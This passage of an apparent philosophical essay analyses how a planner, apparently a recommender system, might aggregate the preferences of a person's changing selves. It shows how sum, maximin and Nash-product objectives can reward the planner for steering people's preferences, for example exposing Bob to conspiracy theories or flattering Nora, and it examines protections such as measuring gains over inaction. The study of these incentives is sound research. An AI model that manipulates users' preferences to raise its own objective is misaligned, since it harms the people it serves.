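The selves in lives 1 and 2 both prefer life 1 to life 2. The selves in lives 2 and 3 both prefer life 2 to life 3, and those in lives 3 and 1 both prefer life 3 to life 1. The principle therefore ranks the lives in a circle, as majority voting does in Condorcet's paradox, even though the two selves consulted in each comparison agree. Consulting all three selves in every comparison would remove the circle, but they do not all agree on any pair, so no life would be ranked above another.

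A rule that adds up scores also has to specify whether to count selves or periods. If every period counts, turning Bob into a believer scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 over ten periods, against 100 for inaction. If each self instead counts once, by its average score while it exists, original Bob contributes −100 and believing Bob 100. The total is then 0, against 10 for leaving him alone, so the rule favours leaving him alone. But counting selves requires knowing where one ends and the next begins. Most people change gradually, unlike Bob, and if Parfit is right that the connections between selves are a matter of degree, there may be no correct number of selves to count.

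## Adding up the satisfaction of successive selves

The utilitarian answer is to add satisfactions up. A utilitarian planner acting for a group adds the members' utilities for its pick, does the same in every later period, and maximises the discounted total. One person has only one self to satisfy at a time, so here the planner adds up the scores that successive selves give to their own periods. Write Uᵢ,ₜ for member i's utilities in period t and aₜ for the pick:

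- for a group: Σₜ γᵗ × Σᵢ Uᵢ,ₜ(aₜ)
- for one person: Σₜ γᵗ × r(t; θ(t))

The second total is the rule of the self of the moment with discounting added. Neither total rewards agreement as such. People who disagree still contribute whatever satisfaction they get from the chosen option, so the planner now loses something by choosing one that everybody dislikes.

### What the axioms settle

Kulkarni and Neth give axioms for the group version. They impose four conditions on how the reward function ranks the alternatives in each profile:

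- *Pareto*: if everyone gets more utility from x than from y, then x earns a higher reward than y.
- *Independence*: whether x ranks above y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- *Anonymity*: the ranking stays the same if people trade utilities with each other.
- *Invariance*: the ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or add a constant to all of one person's utilities.

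The invariance condition allows us to compare gains and losses between people, but not how well off they are. If Ann gains 3 and Ben loses 2 when the planner switches from y to x, we can say that her gain is larger than his loss, but not which of them is better off.

Kulkarni and Neth adapt d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 theorem to prove that a reward function meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks the alternatives in every profile by their total utility. They call a reward *quasi-utilitarian* if it equals f(total utility) for some strictly increasing function f. A policy is *long-run quasi-utilitarian* if it maximises the expected discounted sum of such rewards, and they propose this as a reasonable standard for groups whose preferences change.

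Ranking alternatives by total utility is not equivalent to being quasi-utilitarian, although the paper treats it as such. Suppose the planner's reward is the total utility of the alternative it picks, plus a bonus of 100 in any profile where everyone has the same first choice. The bonus is the same for every alternative in a profile, so it changes no ranking, and the reward still meets all four conditions. But two picks with the same total utility can now earn different rewards, so no single f fits. This planner also has a very strong incentive to produce agreement. The axioms don't rule this out because they only restrict how alternatives compare within a profile, and the planner steers people to move from one profile to another.

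### Ann and Ben again

Even without a bonus, adding up utilities doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose Ann and Ben each get utility 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third. The totals are:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| After z has changed Ben's mind | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9, picking x or y forever is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15. Picking z once and then x forever is worth 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18, so the planner again starts with the option that both rank last. It does so whenever 2γ > 1.5, or γ > 0.75. This improves on the agreement reward, under which the planner starts with z however impatient it is. If second choices were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, γ would have to exceed 0.95. But a patient enough planner will still steer people unless they like their second choice as much as their first.

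Large majorities are much safer under this objective than when the planner is rewarded for unanimity. In the earlier example of a hundred people, the planner rewarded for unanimity converted ninety-nine from y to x because the hundredth could not be moved. If the planner instead adds up satisfaction, with utilities of 1 for a first choice and 0.5 for a second, always picking y is worth 995 at γ = 0.9, while campaigning for x is worth about 823. This planner campaigns for x only if γ is above about 0.998.

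Strength of feeling now matters too. If Ben's utilities are 100 for y and 1 for x, and Ann's are 2 for x and 1 for y, the planner picks y for a total of 101, instead of siding with whoever is harder to persuade. But it would also gain by getting Ann to value y at 100, as Ben does, because the total would then be 200.

These results depend on two things that the axioms leave open, the first of which is the function f. The planner starts with z only when γ is above about 0.87 if the reward is the square root of total utility, or above about 0.56 if it is the square. Kulkarni and Neth's conditions allow both functions.

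The other is how well off Ben is after he changes his mind. Suppose we subtract 0.5 from all his utilities in the new profile, so that he values x at 0.5, y at 0 and z at −0.5. The invariance condition implies that this doesn't change how the planner should rank the alternatives there. But x now has a total of 1.5 after the detour, the same as before it, so the planner has no reason to pick z. The planner gains from the detour only if Ben gets more from x after the change than he did before it, and the axioms assume no way of comparing the two.

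### Letting each self judge the whole life

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, adding up moment-by-moment scores over ten periods gave 800 for constant exposure and 100 for inaction. Letting the self in each period judge the whole life might protect original Bob, since he could then object to what happens after he becomes a believer.

Original Bob objects, scoring ten periods of exposure at −1,000, but he exists for only one period. Believing Bob exists for the other nine and scores the same life at 1,000 in each of them. The sum is −1,000 + 9 × 1,000 = 8,000. Under inaction, original Bob exists throughout and scores the life at 100 in each of the ten periods, for a sum of 1,000. Exposure therefore wins, because nine of the ten scores the planner adds up come from the self who approves of it.

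A defender of the moment-by-moment sum might answer that original Bob has given the wrong score. If he would hate to spend nine periods as a believer, he should give the step that makes him one a score far below −100, and anything below −800 would protect him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets original Bob set his score in response to believing Bob's scores. Believing Bob could then raise his own, original Bob could respond again, and the two would never settle on a pair of scores.

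### Why patience favours steering

Carroll and colleagues' theorem on long horizons generalizes these examples. When outcomes are certain and a preference change is permanent, a planner that does not discount future rewards will cause the change if it raises the long-run average reward and the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because the loss from making the change is limited, while the gain keeps growing. The planner needs a fixed number of periods to bring about the change, and any loss over those periods occurs only once. Afterwards it gains a certain amount per period on average. For Ann and Ben, the detour loses 1.5 in the first period and gains 0.5 in each later one, so it breaks even over four periods and is better over five or more.

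No initial objection is strong enough to change this. Suppose one exposure makes Bob a believer permanently, and original Bob scores it at −10,000 instead of −100. Exposure then beats inaction over 113 periods or more. If a period is a week, 113 periods is a little over two years.

Discounting limits the benefit. At γ = 0.9, believing Bob's later scores add up to 900, compared with 100 for inaction, so the planner leaves original Bob alone if he scores the first exposure below −800. But this protects him only because the planner gives little weight to most of his future. The same planner would also refuse him a painful treatment that made the rest of his life better.

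The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the original version of the story, Bob stops believing as soon as the planner does nothing, so the theorem does not apply, but the planner still steers him. The theorem also does not establish whether the change is bad, since it applies equally to a child who hates piano lessons and grows up to love playing.

### Weighting the selves

Perhaps the mistake is to give every period's self the same weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice should average the utilities of their past, present and future selves, using weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Beliefs don't need averaging, because all the selves want their beliefs to be true and the present self can treat the others' opinions as evidence. Utilities do, because the selves share no such aim for what they value.

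Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she values following rules only slightly more than directing herself, which suits the conservation job better. Police training would make her value rules more, and she would then be happier in the police than she would be in conservation with her present values. Her utilities might be:

| | Police | Conservation |
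|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri after police training | 10 | 1 |

If she goes into conservation, her values don't change. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives weight α to her present self and 1 − α to her future self. The police job is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and the conservation job is worth 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7 and go into conservation if it is above.

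So the result depends on the weights, which the person making the decision sets. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) points out that the theory places no rational constraint on them except that they add up to 1. Pettigrew does argue that some weights are more reasonable than others. He thinks we should give more weight to selves who resemble our present self in their values and share more of its memories, and some weight to past selves if we are benefiting from their sacrifices.

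Burri tests this with a case from the book and its mirror image. Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity, but knows he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Giving more weight to his present self leads him to commit the money, which seems right. Fernanda now wants the portraits and knows she will later prefer charity. The same weighting leads her to commit the money to portraits. Burri notes that the theory could also give more weight to morally better preferences, but a planner setting the weights for somebody else would then have to decide which of that person's preferences are morally better.

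Carroll and colleagues think the proposal is a significant step forward, but raise two difficulties. One is that a self's utilities may already reflect how much it cares about other selves. If original Bob has considered how happy he would be as a believer and still scores exposure at −100, adding believing Bob's score counts that happiness twice. Pettigrew's answer is to separate *local* utilities, a self's own values at one time, from the *global* utilities that combine them, and to apply the weights only to the local ones. This avoids double counting in principle, but someone would still have to get Bob to report his values without considering his future selves.

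The other difficulty is that people may reset their weights at each decision, which can make their plans inconsistent. Suppose Aneri gives a very different future self a weight of only 0.1, so that joining the police is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 and she refuses. A planner then offers her a job as a parking warden, which she values at 4 now and would value at 7 once in it. This job would change her only a little, so she gives that future self a weight of 0.4. The job is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2, and she accepts. As a warden, she values police work at 6, and as a police officer she would value it at 10. With the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, joining the police is now worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, more than the 7 she gets from staying, so she joins. The planner has led her in two steps into a job she would have refused if offered it directly. Aneri can avoid this only by looking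 ahead to the second offer when she considers the first.

### Fixing the weights in advance

Fixing the weights before the planner acts does not stop this if the weights are attached to times, say 0.6 for this year and 0.4 for next year. The planner still decides which future self receives next year's weight. Aneri's future self scores her job at 10 if she joins the police and at 5 if she does not, so the planner can raise the total by getting her to join, which replaces the self who would have given the 5.

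If we instead attach the weights to the selves, the planner can't give a self more influence by creating it or making it last longer. This requires counting every reachable self, whether or not it ever exists, and letting each judge the whole life. For Aneri, the police job is still worth 3α + 10(1 − α), but the conservation job is now worth 5α + 1 × (1 − α), because the police officer she might have become gives it a score of 1. She should now join the police if α is below 9/11 (about 0.82) instead of 5/7 (about 0.71), so these weights favor changing her over a wider range of α.

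The same happens to Bob. If original Bob and believing Bob each have a weight of one half, exposure scores 0 per period and inaction scores −45, because believing Bob dislikes inaction so much. The planner therefore exposes Bob to conspiracy theories to satisfy believing Bob, who does not exist yet and need never exist. The planner would avoid exposing Bob only if original Bob's weight were above about 0.65.

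Fixed weights of this kind remove the planner's reason to create selves for their votes, but they do not stop it from influencing people. They also make the outcome depend on what the planner can do, because a new persuasion technique makes more selves reachable, and each needs a weight. Bykvist would object to counting selves who never exist.

### Comparing one self's satisfaction with another's

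All these sums require a 10 from one self to mean as much as a 10 from another. Adding scores also assumes that only the total matters, but some philosophers think the shape of a life matters too. A life that starts badly and improves can have the same undiscounted total as one that starts well and declines, yet many people would prefer the one that improves.

Pettigrew describes a way to measure a single self's utilities, due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The worst outcome gets a value of 0 and the best gets 1. Another outcome has a utility of 0.7 if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and −100 and 100 would represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Nothing in one self's choices shows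 how its scale compares with another self's.

The economist John Harsanyi assumed that the scales are comparable. According to Carroll and colleagues, his 1953 work was the first in economics to examine welfare under changing tastes in any depth, and it needed comparable judgements from before and after the change. Harsanyi later suggested a way to obtain such judgements. Someone who knows Ben and Camille well can ask themselves whether they would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Answers to enough of these questions, including some about gambles, put Ben's and Camille's satisfaction on one scale.

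People may find it easier to imagine being a later self than being someone else, but Pettigrew observes that in the hardest choices they often can't imagine being the later self. Someone without children, for example, would have to compare losing their job now with being a parent whose child has lost a job. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make such comparisons before becoming parents. A planner would be in an even worse position because it would have to make them for somebody else.

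Another proposal is the *zero-one rule*, which gives every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. Applied to the options in these examples, it changes some of the results:

| | Original scores | Zero-one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, ten periods | exposure, 800 against 100 | inaction, 10 against 9 |
| Aneri | police if α is below 5/7 | conservation if α is above 0 |
| Ann and Ben, γ = 0.9 | start with z, 18 against 15 | start with z, 18 against 15 |

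Adding up satisfaction creates no incentive to steer Bob and Aneri, because their present selves can already have their favourite option and no later self can score higher than 1. It can create one for Ann and Ben, because no option fully satisfies both of them until one has changed.

Pettigrew illustrates a serious flaw in the zero-one rule with a man called Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and takes the value 0. If his best outcome stays the same, everything in between moves closer to 1, even though he may care about those things exactly as he did before. A planner could therefore raise Michael's measured satisfaction by getting him to imagine something worse. Pettigrew concludes that neither Harsanyi's method nor the zero-one rule works for selves, but thinks that a related method does.

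Some comparisons between selves seem possible. Most of us can tell that we are happier than we were during a bad year, even if our values have changed since. But in Aneri's case, a planner needs to know whether the police officer's 10 should be a 6. With α at 0.5, the police job is worth 6.5 if the score is 10 and 4.5 if it is 6, and the recommendation changes.

### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

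Even if scores were perfectly comparable, it would still be unclear whether giving people a new desire and then satisfying it benefits them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines offering to make someone addicted to a drug. They would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection and would always have a supply at hand. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, but going without the injection would be painful. The rest of their life would go on as before.

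If satisfying a desire counts in proportion to its strength, an addict who satisfies a strong craving every morning adds to his total each time. A planner that adds up satisfied desires should therefore addict everyone, provided that it can guarantee the supply, though almost nobody would agree to this. Parfit suggests that we might count only *global* preferences, which are about how one's life as a whole should go. This rules out addicting people, since most would rather not live as addicts, however many desires they could satisfy that way. But a planner can change global preferences too. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he wants to be shown them in every period of his life, including those before he believed them.

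One could instead score a satisfied desire at 0 and an unsatisfied one below 0. The addict then gains nothing from the drug, but the planner now has a reason to get rid of desires it cannot satisfy. For Ann and Ben, this means subtracting 1 from each of their utilities. At γ = 0.9, leaving them as they are is worth −5, because one of them always has to settle for second best. The detour through z is worth −2, because after one bad period neither wants anything other than what they get.

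A distinction that the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg drew in 1996 helps to explain what goes wrong. The view that we should satisfy preferences can mean either that satisfaction itself has value or that the things people prefer do. On the second reading, nobody has a reason to create a desire for the drug, because doing so brings about nothing that anyone wanted. Similarly, by Ann and Ben's initial preferences, changing Ben's mind does not make x any better, so z followed by x forever is worth 13.5 at γ = 0.9, less than the 15 from x alone.

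However, the distinction leaves open whose preferences give things their value. If later preferences also count, once for each period in which someone holds them, then believing Bob's wish for exposure counts nine times and the total is again 8,000. If only the starting preferences count, the planner serves the initial self and risks locking people into what they happen to want now.

Utilitarians can reply that some induced preferences make lives better. Someone who learns to love music gains a new desire, satisfies it often, and seems better off. The addict doesn't enjoy the drug, so a utilitarian who adds up enjoyment instead of satisfied desires can reject the addiction and still approve of the music lessons. Some people also want their preferences to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less, and who could become more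 playful by spending time with his friend Gail.

This reply is partly persuasive, and a ban on influencing preferences would rule out all of these improvements. But adding up enjoyment still gives the planner a reason to make people easy to please. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is considering writing a novel. She knows that writing it would raise her literary standards and that the book would then disappoint her. A planner concerned only with her enjoyment might keep her from writing it, and so from developing better taste.

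The later self's approval also doesn't confirm that the planner has improved a life. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she would not exchange them for the healthy child she could have had. She will then be glad of her decision, even though she should have waited.

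## The worst-off self and the product of satisfactions

Adding up satisfaction lets one self's gain make up for another's loss, which is how believing Bob's nine good periods outweighed original Bob's one bad one. Two well-known kinds of rule limit this trade by giving extra weight to whichever self does badly. One maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off self, and the other maximizes the product of all the selves' satisfactions. Kulkarni and Neth leave rules for the worst-off to future work. Carroll and colleagues doubt both kinds, but they base their doubts on what they call "preliminary investigations", so some examples are useful here.

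### Maximin, leximin and the Nash product

*Maximin* ranks options by the score of whoever does worst, so an option that gives three people 2 each beats one that gives them 1, 100 and 100. Economists often call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Rawls's 1971 work helped draw some attention to this criterion, which gives the worst-off absolute priority, among economists who study redistribution.

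*Leximin* is maximin with a way of breaking ties. If two options are equally good for whoever does worst, it compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Maximin ranks the scores (2, 9, 4) and (7, 2, 3) equally because the lowest score in each is 2, but leximin ranks the first higher because its second-lowest score is 4 instead of 3.

The *Nash product*, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies everyone's scores. If two people share ten points equally, the product is 25, but if one gets nine and the other gets one, it is 9. Doubling anyone's score doubles the product, so raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 50 to 100. A person close to zero therefore gets a lot of weight, but not absolute priority. For n people, the nth root of the product is the *geometric mean*, which ranks options in the same order and is on the same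 scale as the original scores.

These rules need different information about how people's scores compare. Suppose option p gives Ann 1 and Ben 8, while option q gives each of them 3. The table shows what happens if we put Ann's scores on a different scale:

| Ann's scores | Option p | Option q | Maximin picks | Product picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as given | 1 and 8 | 3 and 3 | q | q |
| multiplied by 10 | 10 and 8 | 30 and 3 | p | q |
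| raised by 10 | 11 and 8 | 13 and 3 | p | p |

Maximin requires judgments such as whether Ann is at least as well off with one option as Ben is with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice calls these *level comparisons*. The product doesn't require them, and it gives the same answer whatever units Ann uses. But it needs a meaningful zero, since adding a constant to her scores can change the result. It also doesn't work with negative scores. If two selves each score a life at −100, the product is 10,000, the same as if both had scored it at 100.

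d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe a setting with a natural zero. When a society divides up income and nobody can have less than none, zero is the lowest possible amount. Satisfaction with one's life has no such floor. They also point out that whoever applies a rule of this sort must first choose a comparable set of scores, and that perfectly rational observers can disagree completely about that choice.

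Measuring income or health instead of satisfaction could avoid some of these difficulties. The Encyclopedia suggests that comparisons of resources may be less morally problematic than comparisons of satisfied desires. The switch would also remove much of the incentive to steer people, because persuading them to want less does not raise their incomes. But the planner might then provide income to people who would gladly trade it for free time, a mistake that consulting preferences was meant to prevent.

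### Why both rules steer Ann and Ben sooner

Ann and Ben again get 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third. Picking z still makes Ben adopt Ann's ranking.

Suppose the planner applies maximin in each period and adds up the discounted results. Before the detour, it can at best give one of them 1 and the other 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. Afterwards, x gives both 1. The planner therefore compares 0.5/(1 − γ) for leaving them alone with γ/(1 − γ) for starting with z, and it steers if γ is above 0.5. The product gives the same comparison, since 1 × 0.5 is 0.5 and 1 × 1 is 1.

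The utilitarian planner, which adds up utilities, steers only if γ is above 0.75. Planners that use maximin or the product steer at lower values of γ because these objectives score equal satisfaction higher, and Ann and Ben can be equally satisfied in the same period only if they agree or both do badly. At γ = 0.6, which is too low for the utilitarian planner to steer, a maximin planner picks an option they both hate so that Ben will stop being worse off.

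This happens partly because the planner applies the rules one period at a time. If Ben gets his second choice this week and his first choice next week, neither he nor Ann has much to complain about. The planner can account for this by adding up each person's discounted utility and then applying the rule to the two totals. If it shares out the turns equally, each person's total is 0.75/(1 − γ). Starting with z gives each of them γ/(1 − γ), so under both rules the planner steers if γ is above 0.75, as it does under the sum.

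At γ = 0.9, strict alternation starting with x gives Ann about 7.63 and Ben about 7.37, because Ann's preferred option comes first. A slightly irregular sequence gives them 7.5 each. Both do better if the planner picks z and then x forever, which gives each of them 9, so at this level of patience turn-taking doesn't protect Ben's preference.

Taking turns also requires keeping track of whose turn it is, and a social choice function has no memory. It can only give Ann 1 and Ben 0.5 in every period, or the reverse. With this restriction, a planner using maximin steers if γ is above 0.5, and one using the product steers if γ is above about 0.71.

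A more cautious planner could judge each plan by the lowest score that anyone gets in any period. It would never pick z, which gives both people 0, when x gives them at least 0.5. Multiplying both people's scores across all periods also rules out z, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. But if z were worth even 0.01 to each of them, the product would favour the detour when there are 14 or more periods.

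This caution also doesn't help if campaigns for x win Ben over gradually. Each campaign gives him a score of 0.5, which is no worse than what one of the two has to accept anyway while they disagree. Maximin permits the campaigns, and leximin gives the planner a reason to run them, because the scores of 0.5 end once Ben is won over.

### Fair shares without influence

*Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, 2017) studies how to maximise the Nash product over many rounds, here the product of people's average utilities over all the rounds. In each round, people report how much they value each alternative, and the planner picks one without knowing what they will report later.

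Multiplying people's satisfactions within each round can leave everyone worse off over time. Suppose that in every round, two people can have satisfactions of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1. The product is highest for 1 and 1, and choosing that option every time gives each person an average of 1. Alternating between the other two gives each person an average of 1.5.

Freeman and colleagues examine two simple algorithms. The *greedy* algorithm picks whatever makes the product of people's running totals largest at the end of the current round. The *proportional fair* algorithm, which engineers already use in computer networks, picks whatever gives the largest sum of percentage increases in those totals. The two can choose differently. For example, if two people's totals so far are 1 and 3, and the planner can add either 2 and 3 or 3 and 1, the greedy algorithm adds 2 and 3 because 3 × 6 = 18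 is larger than 4 × 4 = 16. The proportional fair algorithm adds 3 and 1 because 3/1 + 1/3 ≈ 3.33 is larger than 2/1 + 3/3 = 3.

Both algorithms have trouble when someone has received nothing yet, because that person makes the whole product 0 and a percentage increase from 0 is undefined. Freeman and colleagues solve this by crediting such people with an infinitesimally small amount. In effect, the greedy algorithm then gets as many people as possible above zero before it considers the product of the positive totals. They acknowledge that this makes the method no longer fully independent of units.

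The test of the algorithms used data from twelve applications running on Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. In each of 497 rounds, an algorithm chose two of the twelve applications, out of 66 possible pairs, to receive extra electrical power. An application's utility was the number of tasks it completed. Both algorithms achieved about 80 percent of the Nash product that a planner who knew every round in advance could have reached, and the greedy algorithm did slightly better than the other.

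The result shows that a planner can share benefits fairly without much foresight, but it does not address steering. The applications' needs varied from round to round, but the researchers measured them beforehand, and no allocation could change what an application would need later. For future work, Freeman and colleagues suggest modelling changing preferences with a Markov decision process. An earlier version of the paper, *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings* (Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, 2016), includes an algorithm that learns what people tend to want, but it assumes that each round's valuations are drawn independently from the same distribution, so past decisions cannot influence them either.

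The greedy algorithm would take turns between Ann and Ben, because it takes into account only the current round, where z adds nothing to either total. Over a long period, each would average 0.75, for a product of about 0.56. A planner that accounted for what z does to Ben could bring the product close to 1. By the standard used in the Spark test, the greedy algorithm would achieve about 56 percent of the optimum, and the only way to do better would be to change Ben's mind.

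The earlier version also has an example that resembles a person with several selves. A university hiring staff has three aims, research, teaching and service, and treats each as a voter. It can measure research in publications and teaching in course ratings, because the product doesn't require a common unit. Selves with different values seem to pose the same problem, but the product may not be enough to solve it. A planner acting for one person can create a new self, whereas hiring a good researcher doesn't create a new aim.

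### An editor who flatters

Nora is learning to write, and an editor reads her work in ten sessions. The editor has always given honest comments and must now choose whether to continue or to flatter her from the first session. Nora scores each honest session at 5. She would score the first flattering session at 6, but it would permanently change what she wants from an editor. The new Nora would score flattery at 9 and honest comments at 1.

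Original Nora can also judge the sessions that the flattered Nora would have. She scores each of those at 2, because she wants to become a better writer and flattery won't help. This gives the following totals when each self judges all ten sessions:

| | Flattery | Honest comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original Nora | 6 + 9 × 2 = 24 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Flattered Nora | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The numbers are invented, but the conflict is a familiar one: each self prefers the life that suits it. The editor's choice depends on which scores a rule combines, often more than on how it combines them:

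| Scores the rule combines | Sum or average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| each session, judged by the self present | flatter, 87 to 50 | flatter, 8.64 to 5 | flatter, 6 to 5 |
| whole life, all reachable selves | flatter, 114 to 60 | flatter, 2,160 to 500 | flatter, 24 to 10 |
| whole life, each realised self once | flatter, 57 to 50 | honest, 50 to 46.5 | honest, 50 to 24 |
| gains over inaction | flatter, 54 to 0 | honest, 0 to −2,080 | honest, 0 to −26 |

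Under moment-by-moment evaluation, honest comments produce ten scores of 5, and flattery produces a 6 followed by nine 9s. Flattery scores higher in every session, so any sensible way of combining these scores will favour it. Original Nora's opinion of what comes later does not affect the result. The table gives the geometric mean here instead of the product, which has up to ten digits.

Maximin would rule out the flattery if the first session were worth 4 instead of 6. It would also rule out showing conspiracy theories to original Bob, because he scores his first exposure to them at −100. So moment-by-moment maximin can protect people only from changes they find unpleasant. An editor following it would have a reason to begin with a compliment Nora enjoys. If Bob were already a believer, maximin would keep him one, since he would hate the first period without conspiracy theories.

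When both reachable selves judge the whole life, original Nora's judgment counts, but all three rules still favor flattery. Under honest comments, the worst-off self is flattered Nora, with a score of 10, even though she never exists in that case. Under maximin, the editor should therefore flatter Nora, which creates this self, to avoid the low score.

Counting only realised selves avoids this. If the editor stays honest, only the original Nora exists, with a score of 50. Flattery produces both selves, with scores of 24 and 90. The table uses averages and geometric means in this row because a sum or a product would depend on how many selves there are. The ordinary average still favours flattery, but the geometric mean and the minimum don't.

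Of the two results against flattery, the one from the geometric mean is fragile. If flattered Nora scored each session at 10.5 instead of 9, her total would be 105 and the geometric mean would rise to about 50.2, just enough for flattery to win. The minimum would stay at 24 however happy flattered Nora became. Original Nora exists whatever the editor does, so the editor cannot raise the minimum by replacing her with someone more satisfied.

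These conflicts can arise without a dramatic change of personality. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person dividing a fixed budget between periods as a series of selves with conflicting interests. Suppose each self values consumption one year from now at 0.9 times consumption today. To rank whole lives as this year's self does, next year's self would have to value this year's consumption at about 1.11 times its own, and the self a year later would have to value it at about 1.23 times its own. Few people care more about past meals than about present ones, so the selves will disagree about whole lives even if the person never changes a plan. The paper shows that treating the earliest self's utility as the whole person's welfare violates its version of the Pareto condition.

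### Measuring gains over inaction

The last row of the table uses each self's *gain over inaction*, meaning how much better that self rates a policy than the planner doing nothing. Here, doing nothing means the editor keeps giving honest comments. Flattery gives original Nora a gain of 24 − 50 = −26 and flattered Nora a gain of 90 − 10 = 80.

The gains from flattery sum to 54, so the sum still favours flattery. Flattery beats honest comments by the same 54 in the row for all reachable selves, because subtracting a fixed baseline changes every policy's sum by the same amount and so cannot change which is highest. It can change which policy has the highest minimum or product. The smallest gain is −26 from flattery and 0 from doing nothing, so maximin now selects doing nothing.

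A planner that maximises the smallest gain never leaves any of the selves it counts worse off than inaction would. Write G(θ, π) for self θ's gain from policy π, and π\* for the policy the planner chooses. The proof takes one line:

min over θ of G(θ, π\*) ≥ min over θ of G(θ, inaction) = 0

The inequality holds because π\* has the largest smallest gain of all the available policies, and inaction is one of them.

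The Nash product gives the same guarantee only if the planner is limited to policies under which no self has a negative gain. Without this restriction, gains of −3 and −4 would have a product of 12 and rank above inaction. Inaction always qualifies, so the planner always has at least one option. The restriction alone ensures that no self is left worse off, and the planner uses the product only to choose among the policies that remain.

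That decision can still matter. Suppose one policy gives two selves gains of 1 and 30, and another gives them gains of 8 and 9. The first policy has the larger sum (31 against 17), but the second has the larger product (72 against 30) and the larger minimum. Carroll and colleagues mention using a social choice function in this way, to share the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. If some self gains nothing from any policy, every product is 0. The planner could then follow Freeman and colleagues by first letting as many selves as possible gain something, then comparing the products of the positive gains.

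Using gains also solves the problem of finding a zero. If a self adds 10 to all its scores, the 10 cancels out when we subtract its score for inaction. If it multiplies all its scores by 10, every product becomes ten times larger and the ranking of policies stays the same. So the restricted Nash product doesn't require us to compare one self's satisfaction with another's. Maximin's guarantee also holds whatever the units, because changing them cannot turn a gain into a loss, but its choice among acceptable policies still depends on them.

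The product of gains does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia extends to scores that cannot be compared between people. The theorem assumes independence, meaning that the ranking of two options depends only on how people score those two, but the product's ranking also depends on a third option, inaction. What counts as inaction therefore matters a great deal. If Nora's sessions would consist of flattery unless the editor intervened, a switch to honest comments would give original Nora a gain of 26 and flattered Nora a loss of 80, so maximin would leave the flattery in place.

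Under these rules, planning over more sessions no longer favours steering, as it did under the moment-by-moment sum. With H sessions instead of ten, flattery gives original Nora a gain of 4 − 3H, so she loses if there are two or more sessions, and loses more with each additional one. Flattered Nora's gain of 8H grows faster, but it cannot make up for original Nora's loss.

With a single session, both selves gain, original Nora by 1 and flattered Nora by 8. They gain the same amounts if the editor can give honest comments for nine sessions and flatter her only in the tenth. Original Nora would then score the whole series at 51 instead of 50, and flattered Nora would score it at 18 instead of 10. Under the rules, this plan counts as an improvement. The final compliment could be harmless in itself, but by assumption it also leaves Nora with a lasting appetite for flattery, and the scores leave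 out any damage this does after the tenth session.

A different baseline can reverse the result. Carroll and colleagues discuss *minimax regret*, which compares each self's score with the best that self could have had and favours the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the editor must choose between ten flattering sessions and ten honest ones, flattery leaves original Nora 26 short of her best score, and honesty leaves flattered Nora 80 short of hers. An editor following this rule therefore chooses flattery. The rule counts the happiness that flattered Nora misses by never existing as equal to a loss for the Nora who does exist. Carroll and colleagues expect the rule to run into trouble because one could always set the comparison between selves to favour manipulation.

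### The same numbers as music lessons

Nora's numbers also fit Tomas, a child who plays football after school and scores each week of it at 5. His parents could sign him up for ten weeks of violin instead. He scores the first week at 6 because it would be new, and the other nine at 2 each because he expects them to be dull. But if he started, he would come to love playing, and would then score each week of violin at 9 and each week of football at 1.

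The gains over inaction are again −26 for the original Tomas and 80 for the violinist. Maximising the smallest gain and the restricted Nash product both rule out the lessons, so the rules that protected Nora from the editor also prevent Tomas from learning something he would love. Many parents would sign him up anyway, and many adults are glad that theirs did.

Tomas acquires a skill, and his later enjoyment comes from understanding music better. Nora loses interest in the comments that would have improved her writing. This difference doesn't appear in the scores, so any rule that uses only the scores has to treat Nora and Tomas alike, as it did Bob and Diana.

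His parents might reply that the score of 2 is a mistake because Tomas doesn't yet know what it is like to play well. If he would give those weeks a 5 once he understood this, his total for the violin would be 51 and his objection would disappear. This is reasonable to say about a child, but the editor can say the same about Nora. Deciding whose scores to correct brings back the problem of choosing a privileged self.

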